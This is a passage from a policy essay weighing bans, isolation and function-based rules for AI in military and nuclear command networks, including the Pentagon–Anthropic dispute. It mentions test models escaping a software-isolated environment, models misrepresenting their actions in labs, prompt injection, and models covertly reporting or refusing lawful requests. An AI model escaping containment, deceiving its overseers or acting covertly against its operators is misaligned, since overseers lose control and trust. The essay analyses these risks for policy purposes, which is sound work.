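A program that sorted satellite pictures or summarised reports would have left those commanders just as free to refuse. They would have lost that power only if machines could have carried out the orders without them. The argument from refusal is therefore strongest against systems that act, and against advisory systems so widely used that they shape what every officer believes. It is also an argument about future systems, because all three of Forethought's risk factors depend on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, when the report came out.

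Both Forethought pieces propose rules and oversight. The earlier piece recommends that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that autonomous weapons have an off-switch independent of the neural network. The later piece adds comprehensive logs of government AI use and automatic warnings to courts or legislative committees. It favors safeguards that do not slow adoption much, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

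### From warnings to a ban

Forethought would train AI systems to follow the law even when a superior orders otherwise, which would replace some of the protection lost when AI takes over from people who could refuse. It also wants systems in sensitive posts to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. Yet Pistillo and colleagues count covert reporting among the behaviours that make a model an insider risk. A model must be able to disobey if it is to refuse to help a coup, but it could then also leak secrets or block a lawful order. Developers might manage this by telling the model exactly whom it may alert and when, but Forethought concedes that it is hard to say what a system should do when authorities disagree about the law. Soldiers face the same dilemma, but they have military law, courts and long experience to guide them. This is probably the best reason to keep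 learning systems out of posts where refusal matters, and it would remain even if engineers made models much harder to fool.

To extend this argument to a general ban, a supporter has to show that safeguards will fail, and some evidence suggests they will. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians. FAS says that AI companies lack mature testing for high-stakes national security uses, while Pentagon strategy calls for a "wartime" approach to removing obstacles to testing and deployment. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs American autonomous weapons, and that the department could withdraw it at any time.

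Like any other rule, a ban can be dropped. A department that cuts its testing budget to move faster is unlikely to keep a ban for long, and a leader who wants obedient machines could repeal it. One practical advantage of a ban is that an inspector can usually check more easily whether a model is installed than whether it will behave well, except in equipment that arrives with AI built in.

The US Army showed that a military service can enforce a narrow ban when it blocked NIPRGPT, an experimental Air Force chatbot, from its networks in April 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Army cited cybersecurity and data governance, and that the decision revealed a disagreement between the two services. But removing every learning system would be much harder than blocking one chatbot, and the Army's reasons would not apply to a product that met its security requirements.

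### Vaughan's two rules

Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, comes closer to the full conclusion. According to *Firma řízená agenty*, an article in the Czech magazine Computertrends, he set out two rules in a conference keynote: nothing may get into a critical system from outside, and nobody may install AI inside it.

To block outsiders, Vaughan wants critical systems to run on separate networks with dedicated lines. Wherever data has to leave, it would pass through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Private links like those banks once used could connect sites. He dismisses the cost because power companies own so much spare optical fibre that they lease it out. Under the second rule, AI must not serve as a controller, an operator or an agent with access to the valves. A model outside the network may read data sent through a diode but must not send anything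 back.

He argues that making models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, whereas engineers already know how to limit what a model can reach. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test models escaped an environment that relied on a software setting, rather than physical disconnection, to isolate them. He does not oppose AI in general, and his own company runs on AI agents, each checked by a model from another supplier.

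Vaughan's proposed rules cover the power grid, water and sewage works, national payments, air traffic control, emergency dispatch centres, and the command and control of weapons. Everything else would stay connected. The list, as Computertrends reports it, does not include police records or political communication, so the proposal fully covers military networks but not police or political ones.

Vaughan answers four objections to isolation. It is inconvenient, but he would isolate only systems whose capture could cause mass harm. It can also fail, as it did when the Stuxnet malware reached a disconnected Iranian plant at Natanz. Vaughan replies that an air gap protects against software, not against an intelligence service with an agent inside, and that it forces an attacker to find a person, make a plan and get physically close. Some critics fear that isolation would harm innovation, but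 he considers critical systems the wrong place to innovate. Others say that such systems are already isolated, and he points to small waterworks in Minnesota that attackers hit in July 2026 through mobile modems with default passwords.

The official rules he relies on are less strict than his own. He describes the NRC as requiring a diode or an air gap around reactor safety systems, but the federal rule lets the operator choose the method. He cites CISA guidance for sending plant data to a separate AI system, but that guidance also allows small models close to the machinery, which his second rule would forbid.

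Vaughan's distinction between trust and reach gives a good reason to keep an untrustworthy model away from valves and launchers, but it doesn't quite justify a total ban either. A model that runs on an isolated computer and can only label photographs has very little reach, except through the people who believe its labels. To exclude that model as well, Vaughan would need Eckersley's point that an algorithm's recommendations can shape a decision a person appears to make.

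### Disconnection or a ban inside

Set against each danger, the two measures do quite different work.

| Danger | Disconnecting the network | Banning learning systems inside it |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy disguises a truck to fool an image model | No help if pictures of the truck still come in | Removes the model, though the disguise may also fool people |
| A hacker breaks in from the internet | Closes the route | Removes one target and leaves the rest |
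| A model misuses its access | Makes leaks harder but leaves sabotage possible | Removes the danger |
| Machines replace people who might refuse an order | No help | Helps only if the ban also covers machines that follow fixed rules |
| Automated forces on opposing sides provoke each other | No help | Helps, but machines that follow fixed rules can do the same |
| A small group secretly builds its own AI weapons | No help | No help |

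Outside hackers and, to some extent, leaks are the only strong reasons to disconnect a network. The main reasons to ban learning systems inside it are that models are easy to fool and might misuse their access. As Vaughan says, an organisation that accepts both sets of reasons needs both measures.

The value of human refusal is a weak argument for either measure. A launcher that fires whenever a general presses a button leaves no crew who could refuse, even though it contains no learning system, while a photo sorter that does contain one need not replace anybody. Anyone who mainly wants to preserve refusal should require that people hold certain posts, whatever software they use. Exclusion is also limited because the secret weapons programme in the last row does not depend on the armed forces having deployed military AI first. The other three routes to a coup with military AI that Forethought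 describes do, so keeping learning systems out of weapons and their command networks could block them. That would be a considerable benefit if such coups ever become feasible.

### People betray networks too

Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence information to a hostile state. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had access to the identities of American covert agents. Pistillo and colleagues list her alongside Hanssen, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. The agencies responded to such cases with better vetting and monitoring, and kept employing people. A reader may fairly ask why a model that might betray its owners should be banned when a person who might do so gets a background check.

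One reason to exclude learning systems, even though people also leak information, is that agencies cannot do without people, while most command networks ran without learning systems until recently. Adding a model also seldom removes the existing risk. An analyst who uses a chatbot can still copy files, so the agency now has two possible sources of a leak. This argument is weaker if the software replaces analysts, and it matters little if the model prevents more harm than it adds.

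Scale is a better answer, because Hanssen was one official whose colleagues did not share his motives, while copies of a model share the same weights. A flaw in one copy is likely to exist in all of them, and an attacker who learns to exploit it can do so wherever the model runs. Forethought makes the same point about secret loyalties, noting that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Models also differ from officials in that the threat of prison does not deter them.

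In other respects, models are easier to monitor than people. Forethought points out that they write out their reasoning and automatically create records, which other AI systems can check for suspicious behaviour. An agency can also run the same test on a model a thousand times, but it could not realistically test one analyst with a thousand fake bribes. Written reasoning can mislead, and laboratory cases of models misrepresenting their actions are a reason not to rely on it alone. But monitoring people is not especially reliable either, since Hanssen hid his spying for about two decades.

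The possibility of betrayal is too weak a reason for a ban, since anyone with a login could betray the network. The danger that many copies of a model will fail together is a stronger reason, but how strong depends on the model's job. If every copy of a maintenance model makes the same mistake, an army may order the wrong parts for a month, whereas a shared mistake in a targeting model could lead crews in several places to fire on the wrong vehicles before anyone compares their reports. An army could reduce that danger by buying from several suppliers and giving each model a narrow task, but it would then be deciding which jobs models may do rather than excluding them.

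## The case for using them inside closed military networks

The case for enclosed use starts with the amount of information military staffs have to process. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and ships supplies for the US armed forces, handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The Pentagon's AI office is trying to connect 800 sources of data. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, so staff need to order them years before stocks run out. The agency hopes that predictive software will reveal shortages early enough to do so.

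An ordinary database can add up 13 billion transactions, so volume alone doesn't call for a learning system. Models are more useful when nobody can write down the rule, as in searching ten thousand reports by different authors for hints of the same problem. The agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, also described work that no model will do for him, such as getting offices to follow the same procedures. He spoke at a conference held by Google, which supplied the first model on GenAI.mil.

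Armies have a reason to run AI models inside closed networks, because software that compares secret reports with other information has to run where those reports are kept. Ukraine, for example, used software from Palantir to combine commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by a Harvard study group, credits this with helping Ukrainian forces make precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson.

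### Keeping both the secrets and the tool

Viggh and Tsagaratos favour models on isolated networks in their February 2026 report for Lincoln Laboratory. They are mainly worried about the alternative, using a model in a company's cloud. The company can see every question its customers ask, and an army's questions alone can give away a plan. For example, an officer who asks about the load limits of three bridges has told the company which river the army may cross.

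Viggh and Tsagaratos cite the leak of Samsung's confidential source code through ChatGPT. They also warn that training data may be exposed, and that an attacker can hide instructions in text the model reads (prompt injection). Hidden biases in a model could skew reports and the decisions of senior people. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR make it risky to hand intelligence work to a foreign company. Viggh and Tsagaratos recommend isolated models for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, so that each organisation controls its own data and can keep working without the provider.

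Isolating the network addresses some of these worries much better than others. The provider can no longer read the questions, because nothing goes back to it. A hidden instruction can't make the model send files to an outsider, but it can still arrive in an approved document and make the model leave something out of a summary. Isolation doesn't remove any bias already in the model's weights. The GDPR does not cover national security, so complying with it matters more to a hospital than to an army.

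The comparison with cloud models also doesn't answer the argument for excluding models altogether, because an army with no model would keep its questions from the provider just as well. Isolation makes a model safer to use with secrets, but the reasons for wanting one have to come from the volume of work or the threat from rivals.

Running an isolated model has drawbacks that a cloud customer avoids. The army needs its own computers and people to run them, and somebody has to bring in and test each new version. The supplier cannot see the logs, so it can't warn the army about a fault or a pattern of misuse unless somebody reports it. The army also falls behind the commercial market between updates, and the Pentagon's leaders have decided to accept little of that delay.

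### The "AI-first" order

Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has argued that the department long used too little AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo telling the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, would start with seven projects. One would develop agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another, GenAI.mil, would give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models at every classification level.

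Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. An office that refuses to share data with the Pentagon's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove. Military exercises that make no real use of AI face a budget review. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

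The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with a strict air gap. An army that updated its models as carefully as the isolated nuclear plant described earlier would always miss Hegseth's deadline. It could meet the deadline by testing less or, if the supplier allowed it, by testing before the public release. Hegseth and Viggh both want models inside closed networks, but a commander who follows Hegseth will give up some caution to keep the model current.

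### Permission and use

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that some reports count seven companies because Oracle joined later the same day. The official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers Impact Levels 6 and 7 and allows "lawful operational use". The department expects the tools to combine data, help staffs understand a situation and support their decisions. It also promised to avoid depending on one vendor.

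The announcement does not specify any task that a model will do. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that the department's plans for the tools were unclear. In July a letter published by Senator Warren's office (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026) questioned the safeguards against misuse and how little the department had told Congress and the public. The agreements are good evidence that the Pentagon has accepted using models inside closed networks as policy, but they show little about how its staffs work.

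GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025, 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and almost 1.7 million in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If that count is right, about two thirds of the people the platform is meant for used it that week.

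The counts don't all measure the same thing. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, which is hard to believe, because six weeks earlier the department had counted only 1.3 million people who had *ever* used the platform. Those 1.3 million had written "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, or somewhere between 15 and 75 each. That is fewer than four a week, though many people had joined late. One official also told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

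A bigger limitation is that this use takes place outside the secret networks, because the platform's models are cleared only for Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Two million people use the tool for tasks such as filling in travel forms and drafting policy papers. This shows that it is popular for office work, but it is little evidence that an intelligence analyst on a secret network needs it.

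### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude was already on classified networks when Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil ran into trouble that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Hegseth's January memo then required "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

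Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site, takes its dates from the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new terms, which it refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a company's products out of its contracts. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

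Amodei has said that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that his company could not "in good conscience" grant unrestricted access. NDTV Profit reports that he accepts the military's right to make operational decisions. In his view, the two exceptions concern broad areas of use and don't interfere with those decisions.

The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes both incidents. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department on similar grounds. He argued that a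 company may decline the government's business, but that it creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of software that missions depend on.

Courts have reached opposite results under two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation because that law concerns sabotage by an adversary. It also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the person need not be hostile, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought this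 law also required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts, but many other government bodies still use it.

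Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, since any supplier might fall behind its competitors. That lesson holds regardless of who was right. By then most of the classified work, including all of Maven's, ran on other companies' models. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, although he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. The department did show that it could replace its main supplier in about half a year, partly in wartime, but a headquarters that lost its only model overnight would need a replacement much sooner.

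An air gap would not have removed the supplier's influence over the model. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A supplier decides during training what a model will tend to refuse, and those decisions still affect the model after the army installs it on a closed network.

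Some of the court's reasoning about Claude also applies to the models that replaced it. At the hearing in May, one judge in the later majority worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. The Pentagon can fairly answer that the new suppliers agreed to its terms, so they have less reason to object to a mission. But a contract binds only the company, and the model may still refuse or misunderstand a lawful request.

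### If rivals do not abstain

Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer, when asked about calls to slow AI development, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Suppose one army needs an hour to find a mobile rocket launcher in its satellite pictures and its rival, with a model, needs ten minutes. If the launcher moves every half hour, the first army will keep striking empty ground. It could hire more analysts or write better ordinary software, but either would take money and people from other work.

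Abstaining could also put an army at a growing disadvantage. An army that uses models every day learns where they fail, trains its officers and organizes its data, while one that waits does none of this. Mishra and colleagues point out that companies which once banned military use now allow it, so even small states can license a model they could never have built. A latecomer could therefore buy good software fairly quickly, but would need longer to prepare its staff and records.

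The evidence that other armies are adopting these systems is uneven. Mishra and colleagues report that Israel has used two targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, in war, and that NATO uses Maven. Among rivals, American officials worry most about China, but the white paper's evidence on China consists mainly of plans. China published a national AI plan in 2017 and in 2020 affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, as part of modernising its forces by 2035. Its laws can compel companies to help the state's security services. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

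This makes Chinese adoption likely, but a university experiment doesn't show what runs on Chinese command networks. The American case for speed therefore rests partly on a guess about China. Chinese planners have better evidence about American plans because Hegseth's memo is public. Mishra and colleagues warn that too much automation in a crisis could start unintended fighting and leave diplomats less time to stop it. A race encourages both sides to accept that danger.

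### Checking that nobody cheats

Two rivals could escape the race if both kept learning systems out of their command networks and each could check on the other. Arms control inspectors have usually counted objects such as missile silos, which take a long time to build and which satellites can photograph. But a model is a file, and an army could delete it before an inspection and reinstall it the same evening. Inspectors would also have to search the rival's secret networks, and no army is likely to allow a search that would expose its secrets.

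Only an army's own inspectors can easily check for an installed model, because they have permission to look. A rival can detect large data centres by their heavy electricity use, but the same building can serve both a bank and an air force. Smaller models, like the one the US Navy has cleared to run on a single device, don't need a data centre. Very fast reactions in an exercise might suggest that a learning model is choosing, but software that follows fixed rules can also react fast.

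Governments could more easily verify a promise about physical things, such as that every launcher has a crew aboard and cannot fire without it. Such an agreement would preserve the crew's ability to refuse an order, but it would not keep models out of the headquarters that gives the order. Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement on military AI in late 2025, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. A mutual ban on learning systems in command networks seems impossible to verify with present methods, so an army that excludes them should assume that its rivals will not.

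### When the advantage is unreliable

All of this assumes that the army with the model fights better. Small Wars Journal points out that an enemy may gain enough by slowing an AI system down or manipulating its output, without destroying it. If an army has moved its analysts to other work and the model starts missing launchers, it may be worse off than an army that never bought one. Its officers may also take longer to notice the problem, because the screen will still be full of high-confidence labels.

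The Pentagon has been slow to build the office that should help it avoid this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the responsible-AI team had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By April, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan. Its council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to hire more people while the office was being reorganised.

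The staff shortage in one testing office makes it harder to believe that the department knows how large its advantage is, though it does not prove that any system fails, and the armed services do some testing of their own. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations, because testing shows users what a system can and cannot do. On that view, some of the work that Hegseth describes as an obstacle in his memo would show him whether he is winning the race.

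Hegseth's answer is to put systems in soldiers' hands early, collect their complaints within days and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. This could work well for a forecast of spare parts, because a clerk can check the forecast against the stock a few months later. The approach is much less convincing for a model that ranks targets in a war that has not started. Exercises can catch some of the model's mistakes, but its first full test would come against an enemy who had spent years working out how to fool it.

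## The case for admitting some functions and barring others

Supporters of deciding by function would judge each job separately, because a wrong forecast of spare parts is much less dangerous than a wrong ranking of targets. Their clearest example is nuclear command. Hardly anyone wants a machine to order a launch, but software that predicts when a missile part will wear out draws few objections, so the dispute is about the jobs in between.

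### What nuclear command contains

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment, people and procedures through which an American president would learn of an attack, choose a response and get the order to the crews. It has to ensure that weapons always fire on a proper order and never without one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five functions that NC3 supports. Force management covers training crews and maintaining weapons. Planning produces the war plans, situation monitoring tracks forces and possible threats, and decision-making is the consultation over whether to use a weapon. Force direction carries out the decision, including a decision to stop.

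The equipment ranges from satellites and radars to the radio rooms of submarines. *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019) reports estimates of 107 to 240 subsystems.

Much of the US nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) is old. Until 2019 the Air Force still used 8-inch floppy disks in a system that carries messages to nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summary of a February 2025 workshop, reports one reason given by former officials, which is that people are unwilling to take risks with NC3. A replacement has to work from its first day, since there is no safe time for the system to be down. Age and isolation also give some protection, because a hacker on the internet cannot reach an old computer on its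 own dedicated line. The United States is now modernising NC3 along with its nuclear weapons, and FAS sees a chance to decide where AI may be used before contractors build it in.

Specialists disagree about how much AI is already in NC3. FAS reports that the military has used narrow AI tools in early warning for years, while Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. Some of what FAS counts is "classic AI", which follows rules that people wrote and so is not a learning system. But earlier that year, American generals had said publicly that they wanted AI in the next version of NC3.

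### What the commanders want

Major General Ty Neuman, a planner for the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the crew. He expected signals to travel in so many directions that no human operator could tell which paths an enemy had compromised. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also quotes a Space Force colonel who hoped AI would forecast maintenance and help spot cybersecurity trends. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, wanted to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

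The same officers ruled out letting a machine decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised that the president would always make that decision. Cotton said his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

A ban on AI launch decisions would probably not cover Neuman's message router, because the router would make no decisions about war. But if it chose a jammed path, a valid order might never arrive. Neuman also wanted a human to make sure the data is right, because nobody could trust the output if the data were corrupt. An operator with no other source of data could not check this.

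### Sorting the jobs

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, offers five principles for deciding such cases:

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command. Governments should aim for "meaningful" human control, since a person can be "in the loop" and have little to do there.
2. Nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command without looking at the forces it serves. A false warning is more dangerous for a country with silo missiles that it may have to launch before enemy warheads land.
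3. Rivals are unlikely to agree on limits, because inspectors could not verify them.
4. Each country can still reduce the risk from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
5. AI can strengthen human control in some jobs, such as flagging signs that someone with access to weapons has become unreliable, or recognising staff by the way they walk.

The fourth principle comes with six conditions that make a use less risky: mistakes do little harm, businesses already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against known facts, the rest of the system works without the AI, and people can limit the damage if the AI fails. Maintenance forecasts can meet all six. If a forecast leads a crew to replace a pump too early, the crew wastes a pump. Airlines make similar forecasts, and a technician has days to review each one and can inspect the old part to see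 whether the model was right. The crew can also go back to replacing pumps on a fixed schedule.

The case for admitting software that judges whether sensor readings mean a nuclear attack is far weaker. A mistake could start a war, a review of the software's judgment might last only minutes, and no country has a record of real nuclear missile attacks to test the software against. Its designers could at least keep it separate from the older warning displays.

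Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, though he doesn't believe anyone can add them up on a single scale. A simple count would mislead because, for example, the stakes of a program that recommends nuclear strikes would outweigh its advantages even if it were easy to disconnect and people had hours to review its recommendations.

In early 2025 the participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for assessing proposals to put AI into NC3. The federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by a policy fellow, explains how the government could produce some. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that looks after the warheads would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it.

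Testers would measure how often a model invents facts when given data like that it would handle in service, which may be secret. They would also stage attacks on the model and its operators, and watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test is probably the most useful, since a model that scores well alone may still lead an exhausted officer to stop checking its output. The memo sets no score at which a system would fail, so the framework would organise the argument over each use but not settle it. The FAS workshop's report sensibly suggests asking, before any testing, whether a change of doctrine or a simpler upgrade would do the same job with less risk.

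### The argument for a dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin would automate much more. In a 2019 article, "America Needs a Dead Hand", they proposed an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued, in a passage Reiner and Wehsener quote, that Russian and Chinese modernisation is shrinking the time American leaders would have to detect a launch, decide what to do and direct a response. They repeated the proposal in 2024.

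The argument has force. A president would have at most tens of minutes to respond to incoming missiles, and possibly much less. An enemy who believed a sudden strike could kill the president before any order went out might be tempted to attempt one. A system that was certain to retaliate would remove that temptation, and it would have to work without leaders because they might be dead. Lin wrote in 2025 that no serious proposal had emerged for entrusting a computer with the launch decision, so he either overlooked this one or did not consider it serious.

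History offers less support for automatic launch than the name "dead hand" suggests. Perimetr, the Soviet system often called by that name, used rockets to broadcast launch messages if other communications had failed, but according to Reiner and Wehsener, humans were to stay involved no matter what. The United States had a similar rocket relay but never built it into a dead hand, for fear of accidents.

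Reiner and Wehsener think rivals of the United States are probably moving to put new kinds of AI into their nuclear command systems. They want the United States to respond, but they don't think the response has to be a dead hand. They identified 99 subsystems from public sources and asked experts which could use deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI. About 39 per cent were plausible candidates, in areas such as signal processing and communications, although none of the designers they spoke to planned to use it. Reiner and Wehsener also worried that small errors would build up if many subsystems fed one another.

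A government can also gain time for a decision without automating it. Submarines that an enemy cannot find can retaliate long after an attack, so a president who relies on them does not have to fire on a warning. Lin points out that a country without silo missiles would have none to launch in a hurry. Some participants in the FAS workshop feared that AI would shorten the time for a decision, because faster analysis encourages leaders to act faster. A supporter of automation could answer that AI may one day help enemies find the submarines, which both Lin and Shanahan regard as a danger. That would bring back the pressure to respond quickly and the risk of responding to a false alarm.

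### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system's sensors send alerts about everything from forest fires to space launches, and that 1 alert in 100,000 comes from a real attack. A detector catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other alerts.

Out of 10 million alerts, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the remaining 9,999,900, which comes to about 10,000 false alarms. So only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real:

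P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

A machine that launched at every alarm would be wrong about 99 times in 100. The same detector could still help analysts, because it would cut 10 million alerts to about 10,100 that deserve a closer look, though it would miss one attack. This is a strong argument for admitting systems by function, since a detector can be reliable enough to direct an analyst's attention but far too unreliable to trigger a launch.

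Attacks are more likely in a crisis, but even if 1 alert in 1,000 were real, an alarm would be right only about half the time, which is far too unreliable for an automatic launch. A second detector of the same quality would help much more. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent and both raised the alarm, the chance of a real attack in the original example would rise to about 91 per cent. This is why warning centres look for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. But if one learning system interprets both sets of readings, a single mistake could produce both alarms, and most of the gain would disappear.

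Lowther and McGiffin's supporters could also propose that the machine fire only after sensors had detected nuclear explosions on home soil and nobody in command had answered, which would make false alarms much rarer. Such a system might deter an enemy who hoped to kill the president, but it would not help a living president with ten minutes to decide. Lowther and McGiffin made their proposal because decision time was shrinking.

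### What governments have promised

No treaty keeps AI out of nuclear command. The closest thing to a binding rule is American law, and so far it is weak. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. ETO AGORA's entry, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, shows that Congress enacted the section under the heading "Sense of Congress". The section sets out a policy but doesn't ban any particular system.

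In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text after the November elections, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outcome uncertain.

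| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy; a later administration can change it |
| UK defence AI strategy, 2022 | Human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use the country makes of AI | Policy |
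| Working paper by France, the UK and the US, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use; no mention of AI | Non-binding |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Non-binding |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise weapons' functioning, the validation of orders or the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision | Enacted statement of policy, with no specific ban |
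| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications | Recommendation |
| Senate committee bill, fiscal year 2027 | No AI in any decision to launch or detonate; targeting left open | Would bind the Pentagon, but was not law in mid-November 2026 |

The promises from 2022 cover more than the later ones. The American review and the three-country paper cover actions that *inform* a decision, which seems to include an AI summary of warning data. The US-China statement and the Senate ban cover only the decision. Shanahan notes that the State Department removed a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons from the final version of its declaration on military AI. FAS counts four of the five major nuclear powers as having made some political statement on human control. Lin quotes statements from the United States, Britain,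 France and China, which leaves Russia as the fifth.

### Conditions for agents elsewhere

Logistics and office work are much safer places to start, but an AI agent there can still place orders and change records. In late 2026, security specialists proposed conditions an organisation should meet before it lets agents in.

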